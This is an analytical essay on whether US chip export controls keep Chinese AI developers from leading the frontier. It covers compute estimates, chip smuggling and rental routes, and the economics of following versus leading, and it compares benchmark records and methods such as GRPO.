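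Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, were short of compute because of both the export controls and a lack of capital. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba's plan averages less than $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 and have since raised that figure.

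Microsoft outspends Alibaba by about four and a half to one. If the two were typical of their countries, and if a dollar bought as much compute in both, spending alone would produce a compute ratio of about four and a half, less than half of Pilz and Khan's ten. But a dollar buys less compute in China, and the controls are a large part of the reason. Epoch AI reports that buyers of smuggled chips can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese chips are not an equal substitute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and blames the controls for holding Huawei back. The controls also widen the spending gap, since Tencent's budget would have been larger if there had been more chips to buy.

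American developers also had a head start. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls. The longest lag in Epoch AI's record, 14 months, began with that model, so the controls did not start it, although they may have helped to prolong it. Since then the leaders' advantages have reinforced one another. Wang points out that American laboratories earn far more revenue, which pays for chips and salaries, and that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they have more compute there.

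China's chip purchases before October 2022 are a poor guide to what it would have bought later without the controls. In the two years when the A100 was on open sale, Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of them, equivalent to only 62,000 H100s. But hardly anyone was then buying AI chips in the quantities that became normal after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The AI boom and the controls began within weeks of each other, so there is no record of unrestricted Chinese buying during the boom.

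In 2026 there were not enough chips even for American companies. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast these companies can build data centres. When supply is fixed, every chip that the controls keep from a Chinese buyer is available to someone else, usually an American company, which strongly affects the ratio of American to Chinese chips. If the United States has 16 million chips and China has two million, the ratio is eight. Moving two million from the United States to China reduces it to 3.5. But Chinese buyers would have had to outbid the richest companies in the world for those two million chips.

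Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage as well. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong match 600,000 H100s in arithmetic power, which is more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. TIME cites an estimate that the American rule of January 2026 could have let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of AI chips Chinese manufacturers were likely to make that year. Washington had agreed to allow those sales, so the presumption of denial can't explain why Chinese developers went without the chips.

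The controls probably account for a substantial part of the present gap in compute, and for more of the shortage in training than in inference. Nobody can calculate a precise share, because there are no reliable estimates of how much Chinese companies would have spent without the controls or how many chips Nvidia would have sold them. The two countries probably would not have had equal compute even without the controls, because the American companies were richer and had started earlier.

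### How chips reached China anyway

Chinese developers always had more compute than the controls were meant to leave them. Many of the chips counted as Chinese contain silicon dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. American rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020, but other companies placed orders on its behalf. Allen reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies for its Ascend 910B chip this way. The newer 910C combines two of these dies. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million dies in total. Huawei could therefore have made almost all of these chips from TSMC's dies, though its Chinese supplier, SMIC, certainly made some of the dies. The two models supply more than three-quarters of the compute that ChinaTalk classes as domestic.

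Nvidia and AMD also designed chips to fit the rules. The A800, H800, H20 and AMD's equivalent of the H20 make up about 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China imported legally. The H800 had the same arithmetic power as the H100, and China bought 116,000 of them in the year before BIS restricted the chip.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI added up the chips that American prosecutors and journalists have reported as smuggled or missing, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nearly half come from one indictment, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Another large share comes from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Courts have not yet tested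 most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China, including those nobody had detected, in two ways. The first assumed that investigators find between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, most likely about a quarter, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, and gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about as much computing power as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time.

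The real figure may be higher by now. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is equivalent to about a million H100s, each of which needs about 1.4 kilowatts including networking and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it ships, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through other countries appear only in China's figures. Ordinary servers explain some of the difference, but the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contained AI hardware.

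Renting was the largest source and was mostly legal until November 2026. Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large training runs. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but in training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Nanos and colleagues note that, even under the November rule, Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, presumably because chips delivered there are never exported.

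On ChinaTalk's figures, these four routes could account for as much as nine-tenths of China's compute. The lag of four to eight months therefore arose under partial denial, and we can't infer from it how Chinese developers would have fared under tighter controls. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in April 2026 that without Western chips, memory and machines, and without capabilities stolen from American models, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". The committee may be right that China depends on all of these, but nobody has observed how Chinese developers would do without them.

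The gaps have narrowed since November. Besides limiting rentals, the new rule requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed on its blacklist of foreign companies. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators there who had signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

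## Why might a shortage of compute allow following but prevent leading?

Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of their American rivals, yet their models are only months behind. Defenders of leadership denial have to explain why such a large shortage causes such a short delay, and why it would still stop China from taking the lead. They usually answer that a follower mainly needs compute for a training run that works, while a leader also needs it to find out which run will work.

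### What makes following cheap

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, compared AI chips to production lines in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A factory with few lines can still build one flagship product by devoting most of them to it, but it can't experiment with many new products or supply a large market. Similarly, a Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one training run can match an American company that uses only a fraction of its chips for such runs.

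Concentrating enough chips in one cluster gets harder as training runs grow. Heim estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to replace a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and the larger cluster would use more power and be harder to coordinate. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. In December 2025, they were still about eight months behind on Epoch AI's index.

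The price of any given capability also falls every year. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. Prices fall because chips and algorithms improve. The controls keep the best chips from China, but they do little to stop it from using better algorithms.

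A follower can use the leader's results to narrow its search. Before anyone has built a model with some new skill, a developer doesn't know which of many methods will produce it, or whether any will. Once a rival has released such a model, the developer knows that the skill is achievable. It may also learn how to produce it from publications and rumours, or by working backwards from the model's behaviour (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Committing half of a company's chips to a proven idea is much less risky than committing them to an unproven one.

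Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves still more because it gives the follower worked solutions it would otherwise have to buy from experts or find by trial and error. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. But distillation transfers only what the stronger model can already do. A developer that combines lessons from several models, or trains its own model further, may overtake all of them in some field. That extra progress has to come from the developer's own research and compute.

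### Why the leader stays ahead as costs fall

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as the follower. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. If a developer invests *i* dollars in compute for training, the performance *p* of the resulting AI model is

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h converts dollars into calculations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts calculations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that a given investment buys, including for the developer that was already ahead.

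Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new capability takes 100 units of compute and that better methods halve this requirement every year. One company has 100 units, a second has 25 and a university group has one. The first company can build the capability immediately, the second in two years and the university group in almost seven. By the time the second company does so, the first company's 100 units can do what would have taken 400 at the start. Its effective compute has grown by 300 units, compared with 75 for the second company, so it has already reached capabilities that the second still lacks.

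This is why Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover new capabilities first. Every developer passes the same thresholds in the same order, and the one with the most compute always reaches them first. The others' delay depends on how much less compute they have and how quickly methods improve.

The model first assumes that investment stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Large companies have widened the gap by increasing their spending faster than small ones and keeping many of their discoveries secret. But when a company releases a model's parameters, others get its capabilities without having to train anything. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99%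 accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful lead on that task.

The assumption that everyone has the same methods is the most important one for China. A follower can lead if its advantage in algorithmic efficiency exceeds the leader's advantage in compute. If the leader's training run uses ten times as much compute, the follower's methods must be more than ten times as efficient. But if the follower concentrates enough chips on one run to match the size of the leader's, slightly better methods are enough. Whether a shortage of compute prevents leading therefore depends largely on how much compute it takes to find better methods.

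### What going first costs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models it never released and other research.

Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents included projections for the end of the year, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research costs over time. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. Even at the top of both ranges and at $3 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research budget. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere in 2024. That may not be true of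 OpenAI today, since Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The periods differ slightly, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Developer | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
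|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else. This fits the argument that a follower should need fewer experiments because it can learn from others. But Z.ai, also a follower, divided its budget almost as OpenAI did. MiniMax's result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and without those models its share for final runs would also be about 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Their figures are better evidence that followers also need many experiments than that followers can skip them.

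A larger research budget makes a breakthrough more likely. Suppose that a leader has enough compute to test ten ideas this year, a follower has enough to test one, and each idea independently has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough. The leader's chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for the follower.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the leader succeeds | 59% |
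| Both succeed | 7% |
| Only the follower succeeds | 3% |
| Neither succeeds | 31% |

If the leader succeeds and the follower does not, the leader has usually used compute on about nine failed tests. The follower can then use its single test on the idea that worked. Following takes one test, whereas a developer searching alone needs ten on average to find something new.

The example probably exaggerates the leader's advantage. A sensible developer tests its best ideas first, so the tenth is less likely to work than the first. Ten versions of the same idea may all fail for the same reason. On the other hand, the example assumes that every test uses the same amount of compute and gives a clear result, and in AI research large tests often give the clearest results.

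Some methods work much better at a large scale than at a small one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that had only enough compute for the small run might mistake the 10% gain for noise and drop the idea. A follower that has seen the large run succeed would know not to drop it.

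In one real case, a developer with very few chips could have recognized a better design, though not how valuable it would become. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was already about six times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ calculations, and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The researchers projected a 91-fold gain at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017.

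### Smaller training runs at the frontier

The training runs behind frontier models are smaller than many outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A reply there pointed out that the figure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos Preview and Fable 5, could have used more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

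According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

The larger Chinese companies could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and Denain and Wu assume that developers get between 15% and 35% of that speed in the main stage of training. At 25%, the run would take about 47,000 H100s 100 days. That is less than 2% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to rent in December 2025 could finish the run in about four months. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would take more than six years.

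Kaplan's account therefore weakens the version of the argument in which China cannot lead because it lacks the computing power for a large enough training run. If Tencent had known exactly how Anthropic trained its models, it could probably have trained several of them itself. The size of the run may still be an obstacle for those that used more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending fits that description. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that served customers, so the total doesn't measure how much research the company did. But at $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $225 million. A developer that could afford only the final run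 would have about 2% of what Anthropic spent that quarter, and nothing left for finding the method.

### How much compute does it take to find better methods?

Anthropic has called improvements in algorithms "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as extra chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the search for them as a process with two inputs, researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Economists often describe such a process by raising each input to a power and multiplying the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version in which

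pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

On this formula, a developer with the same amount of labour and a tenth of the compute would progress at 10^−0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's pace. It would need six to seven times as much labour to match that pace. A tenfold shortage would therefore slow research a great deal without stopping it. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, and Cotra's version gives the two inputs roughly equal weight, which would reduce the pace to 32%.

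A developer that progressed at a third of the leader's pace would keep falling further behind. Chinese developers have not clearly fallen further behind since late 2025. Either they get much of their progress from other companies' discoveries, or research depends less on compute than the formula implies. The first explanation supports leadership denial, because copying can't put anyone in front, but the second undermines it.

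Some evidence supports the second. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute used per innovation doubled every year. But Barnett doubted that limits on compute alone would slow innovation much. However, the catalogue contains only ideas that worked, and a developer at the frontier must also use compute on ideas that fail. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

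Barnett's annual doubling suggests that scarce compute will matter more in future, at least for compute-intensive innovations. Whether it will matter more for China depends on how fast Chinese developers' research compute grows. A Chinese developer whose research compute also doubled every year could still run the same kinds of experiments relative to the frontier.

### Choosing better experiments

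A developer with few chips could compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute good choices save. It set eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model, and allowed 40 hours on one H100 for each. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI model wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

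The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best human attempts to reach the same result. A result that took an expert 40 hours of computing time would typically have taken the model about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the real advantage could be slight or very large. The human baseline was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, paid them to study the field first, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each problem.

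A saving of 2.3 times is useful, but it is far smaller than a tenfold shortage and hard to keep from the leader. If only the follower in the earlier example chose experiments this well, its one test would be worth 2.3 tests, and its chance of being the only one to make the breakthrough would rise from 3.5% to 7.5%. If the leader improved as much, its ten tests would be worth 23, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and the follower's chance would fall to 1.9%. Better research judgement therefore helps the follower to lead only if its judgement is better than the leader's.

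The leader is more likely to have the advantage at present. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as well as American models, but left the two Chinese models out of their trend because neither was at the frontier when it was released. Among frontier models, the compute advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved at a steady rate instead. The models' best scores within the 40 hours, relative to the experts', doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models were rapidly getting better at matching an expert's result with fewer resources, but their ability to exceed it was improving less quickly. Matching a known result is closer to what a follower does than exceeding it is.

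Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final solutions for new ideas. Most used standard methods or combined existing ones, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the problems may have been too small to require it. Every problem fitted on a single chip, and most came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the compute advantage of the two models they tested roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

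TasteVal measures time on a single chip, so it is an imperfect guide to the value of a large cluster. A developer running experiments one at a time can learn from each before choosing the next. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten experiments at once, but it has to choose all ten before seeing any results. Ten times as many chips may therefore produce less than ten times as much progress. This is another reason to expect a tenfold shortage to slow the follower less than it might appear.

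### Where scarcity only changes the odds

The case that a compute shortage prevents leading is strongest for capabilities that take a very large training run or many large experiments to discover. Even a developer with excellent judgement can't run an experiment that needs more chips than it has. The case is also strong that a shortage prevents a developer from leading in every field at once, because chips used to build a better coding model can't also be used to look for breakthroughs in mathematics, biology and video.

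A follower could still be first to a breakthrough that begins with an idea that takes little compute to test. In the example with ten tests against one, the follower had only a 3.5% chance of being the sole discoverer in any one year, but a 30% chance of doing it at least once in ten years. A larger Chinese company might be able to run three tests to an American company's ten, which would raise its chances to 9% a year and 63% over the decade. Competition among several American companies would lower these figures, but those companies keep their results from one another and probably repeat many of the same experiments.

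A developer short of compute can still make an important discovery or briefly have the best model in some field, so the claim that a follower "never" goes first is too strong. Only the historical record can show how often this happens. The weaker claim that such leads will be rare and short is easier to defend, because American companies can follow too. If a Chinese developer publishes a better method, or releases an open-weight model from which others can work it out, an American rival can test the method once and then apply it with several times as much compute. Secrecy would make the lead last longer, but the developer would have to give up the open releases through which most leading Chinese models have reached their users.

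## Has a developer short of compute ever set the frontier?

No Chinese model has yet been the best in the world on a broad set of tests. But Chinese developers have invented methods that others adopted, and one of their models ranked first at building web pages. These achievements are compatible with leadership denial, which only requires that a shortage of compute keep a developer from being first overall.

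### The American record since 2023

The strongest evidence for the claim is that only American models led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. By then, four American companies each had a model that scored higher than any Chinese model.

| Developer | Model | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 159.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 148.8 to 157.2 |
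| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.7 to 152.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 145.1 to 149.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.8 to 153.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.8 to 147.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 141.0 to 147.2 |

Kimi K3 came closer in July 2026 but scored about four points lower than Claude Fable 5. Moonshot said only that K3's performance was approaching Fable's, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

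Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a similar verdict in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at Davos on 20 January 2026. He thought Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind but had yet to show that they could "innovate beyond the frontier", according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He considered ByteDance the most capable of them, which fits the idea that compute matters, because ByteDance has far more of it than DeepSeek. But Hassabis ran a competing business, and he was speaking six months before K3. He also set a standard for innovation that few companies anywhere would meet. In the same interview he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, including the Transformer.

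Less than four years of results can't show that a developer short of compute will never lead. If China had a 10% chance of taking the lead each year, independently of the other years, there would still be a 66% chance of seeing no Chinese lead in four years. With a 25% annual chance, the figure would be 32%, and with a 50% chance, 6%. The record therefore makes it unlikely that China had an even chance each year, but it is little help in telling "never" from "once a decade". With a 10% annual chance, it would take about 28 years for the probability of seeing no Chinese lead to fall to about 5%. The early part of the record is also a poor test of scarcity, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 before the chip controls began.

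### Methods that spread from China

DeepSeek has published several methods that other developers now use. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, uses a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward the model being trained will earn, then makes answers that beat the prediction more likely. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so it takes a lot of memory and computing time.

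GRPO does away with the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage of answer *i* = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If the model had been right three times, each right answer's advantage would have been only +0.6. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one.

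According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, but usually needs many more answers to each question. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers use GRPO mainly to train reasoning when memory is scarce.

DeepSeek published GRPO, an important training method, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. But DeepSeek did not release its own reasoning model, R1, until January 2025, four months after o1.

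A second method concerns mixture-of-experts models. For each word, a component called the router gives every expert (a section of the model) a score and sends the word to those with the highest scores. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus, bᵢ, to each expert's score when the router makes its choice. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for updating it:

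bᵢ ← bᵢ + η · sign(n̄ − nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of words that expert *i* has just received, n̄ is the average for all experts, and η is a small fixed step. Each update subtracts η for an overloaded expert and adds η for an underused one. Suppose one expert scores 0.50 for a certain kind of word and another scores 0.48. If the first stays overloaded and the second underused, the second will overtake the first after 11 updates with a step of 0.001. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on this rule, but it keeps a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalances within a single text.

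The American developer Arcee adopted both this method and DeepSeek's layout for the experts. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee used nearly the standard version in its two smaller models, but early training runs of the largest were unstable. Arcee suspected that the fixed step partly caused this, because a bonus that always changes by the same amount can never settle on the right value. It switched to a step that varies in size and takes account of earlier updates. In this case an American company improved a Chinese method, when it is usually the other way round.

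The third example, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, has spread within China. An ordinary Transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's method selects a limited number of earlier words and does the full calculation only for those. Chan told Congress that Z.ai and other Chinese developers had adopted it. He considered such work genuine innovation and argued that distillation could not fully explain China's progress.

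All three methods save memory or calculations, as one would expect from developers with few chips. They show that a shortage of compute does not prevent useful inventions. Their influence on the frontier is harder to judge, because the leading American companies reveal little about how they train their models. Those companies may use DeepSeek's methods, or may have found similar ones earlier and kept them secret. Outsiders can establish only that DeepSeek was the first to publish.

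### First place on one task

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a Chinese model leading on a particular task. In late July 2026 it led Arena's ranking for front-end development (building web pages) with 1,679 points. It was 48 points ahead of the next model, according to 中财网's *Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. On the usual scale for such ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, users would prefer K3's page to its closest rival's about 57% of the time.

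That lead is real, but it is small and limited in scope. K3 was fourth in Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, and it was far behind in hacking. A developer that specialises can top one ranking without being the best overall, and this will happen more often as the number of rankings grows. Many such results could be consistent with leadership denial. They would start to count against it if Chinese models led in fields that feed back into AI development, such as designing experiments, or in so many fields at once that "particular tasks" no longer described them.

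### Leads in price, openness and robots

K3 also cost users 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Axios reported. A low price may reflect efficient engineering or thin profits. Either way, a slightly less capable model has not set the frontier, although its much lower price may win more customers.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models too. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Alibaba's Qwen had become more popular than Meta's Llama. But the owners of the strongest American models keep the parameters private, so the Chinese lead reflects what each side chooses to release more than what it can build.

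Embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, is a harder problem for the claim. Beijing believes that true dominance in AI will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025). If Beijing is right, an index made up largely of questions and computer tasks measures the wrong frontier. However, China's lead is mainly in production. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but Chan credits Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind with the best AI models for robots, and Waymo and Tesla with the lead in self-driving cars. American companies may struggle to manufacture robots on the Chinese scale, but chip controls would not affect that disadvantage, which would lie in factories and suppliers.

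### Is compute the reason?

Chinese developers have not led, but the record does not show that a shortage of compute stopped them. American companies with plenty of compute have also failed to lead. Google is among the world's largest investors in AI infrastructure, but in August 2026 its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several of its top researchers had left, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president at Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times on 29 November that the company was back in the leading group, according to *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Compute is evidently not enough to secure a lead, but it could still be necessary for one, and leadership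 denial requires only that it be necessary.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. But OpenAI was not short of compute, since it also had billions of dollars' worth for research.

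Anthropic in 2024 may be the closest case to a developer with less compute reaching the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, scored 130.0 on Epoch's index, while even the November version of OpenAI's flagship GPT-4o scored 129.8. Anthropic has recently increased its spending on compute about fourfold a year, to almost $10 billion a quarter. If its spending grew at the same rate before, it was about $600 million a quarter in autumn 2024, half of what OpenAI spent on research compute alone. That estimate is rough and the two scores are effectively tied, but the comparison suggests that a developer with half its rival's compute can compete for first place, although none has yet done so with a tenth.

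Lack of money is a rival explanation, but it is hard to separate from lack of chips because most Chinese start-ups lack both. Access to talent is another possible explanation. China trains many excellent researchers, and Chan noted that Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. Some of them work in the United States, so the figure overstates the talent available to Chinese companies. After K3's release, the American investor Vinod Khosla blamed US immigration policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*), presumably because it drives away people who would otherwise work for American companies. Compute also attracts researchers, so the controls could hold China back by making recruitment harder.

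Chinese developers may also follow rather than lead because it is cheaper. If customers will accept a model six months behind, going first may not be worth the cost. Chan says Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, not to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board. A cheap model close to the frontier is good enough for those sectors. If following is a choice, the controls explain little of the gap, and China could change its mind.

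This explanation fits the government better than the companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building general intelligence. Z.ai, like OpenAI, spends most of its research compute on work other than final training runs, which would be odd for a company content to copy. Chan also attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so the choice to follow may result from scarcity. One test would be to see how these companies used additional compute. Those that follow by choice would mostly serve more customers, while those held back by scarcity would run more experiments.

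### What would refute the claim

The claim would be wrong if a developer with far less compute than its rivals released the best model overall and kept the lead. Its lead on Epoch's index would have to exceed one point to rule out a tie. The model would also have to lead on private tests, because Chinese models have often done worse on those than on public ones. Three months is a reasonable minimum for the lead to last. If an American company released a stronger, already finished model within days, the Chinese model would never have been at the frontier.

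A less dramatic result would also count, such as a Chinese model showing an important new capability that no American company had, even privately, and that American companies then spent months reproducing. One such case would disprove the claim that Chinese developers never lead, and several would make it hard to maintain that they rarely do.

The developer's compute matters as much as its score. If ByteDance took the lead with as many chips as Anthropic, the controls would have failed to keep ByteDance short of compute, but this would not disprove the claim that a developer short of compute can't set the frontier. Defenders of that claim could explain away any Chinese success by saying the developer must have had more chips than anyone realised. To prevent that, analysts would need to publish estimates of each developer's compute before they know which developer leads.

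## Under what conditions can a lag stay constant?

A follower stays the same number of months behind only if it improves as fast as the leader, and small differences in pace add up. When scaling01 fitted a separate trend to each company's best models on Epoch's index, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Anthropic 18.1, not counting Mythos Preview. If two developers' scores keep rising in straight lines, the lag between them grows every year by

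12 × (1 − follower's pace / leader's pace) months.

Moonshot's lag would grow by less than half a month a year against OpenAI, but by almost three months a year against Anthropic.

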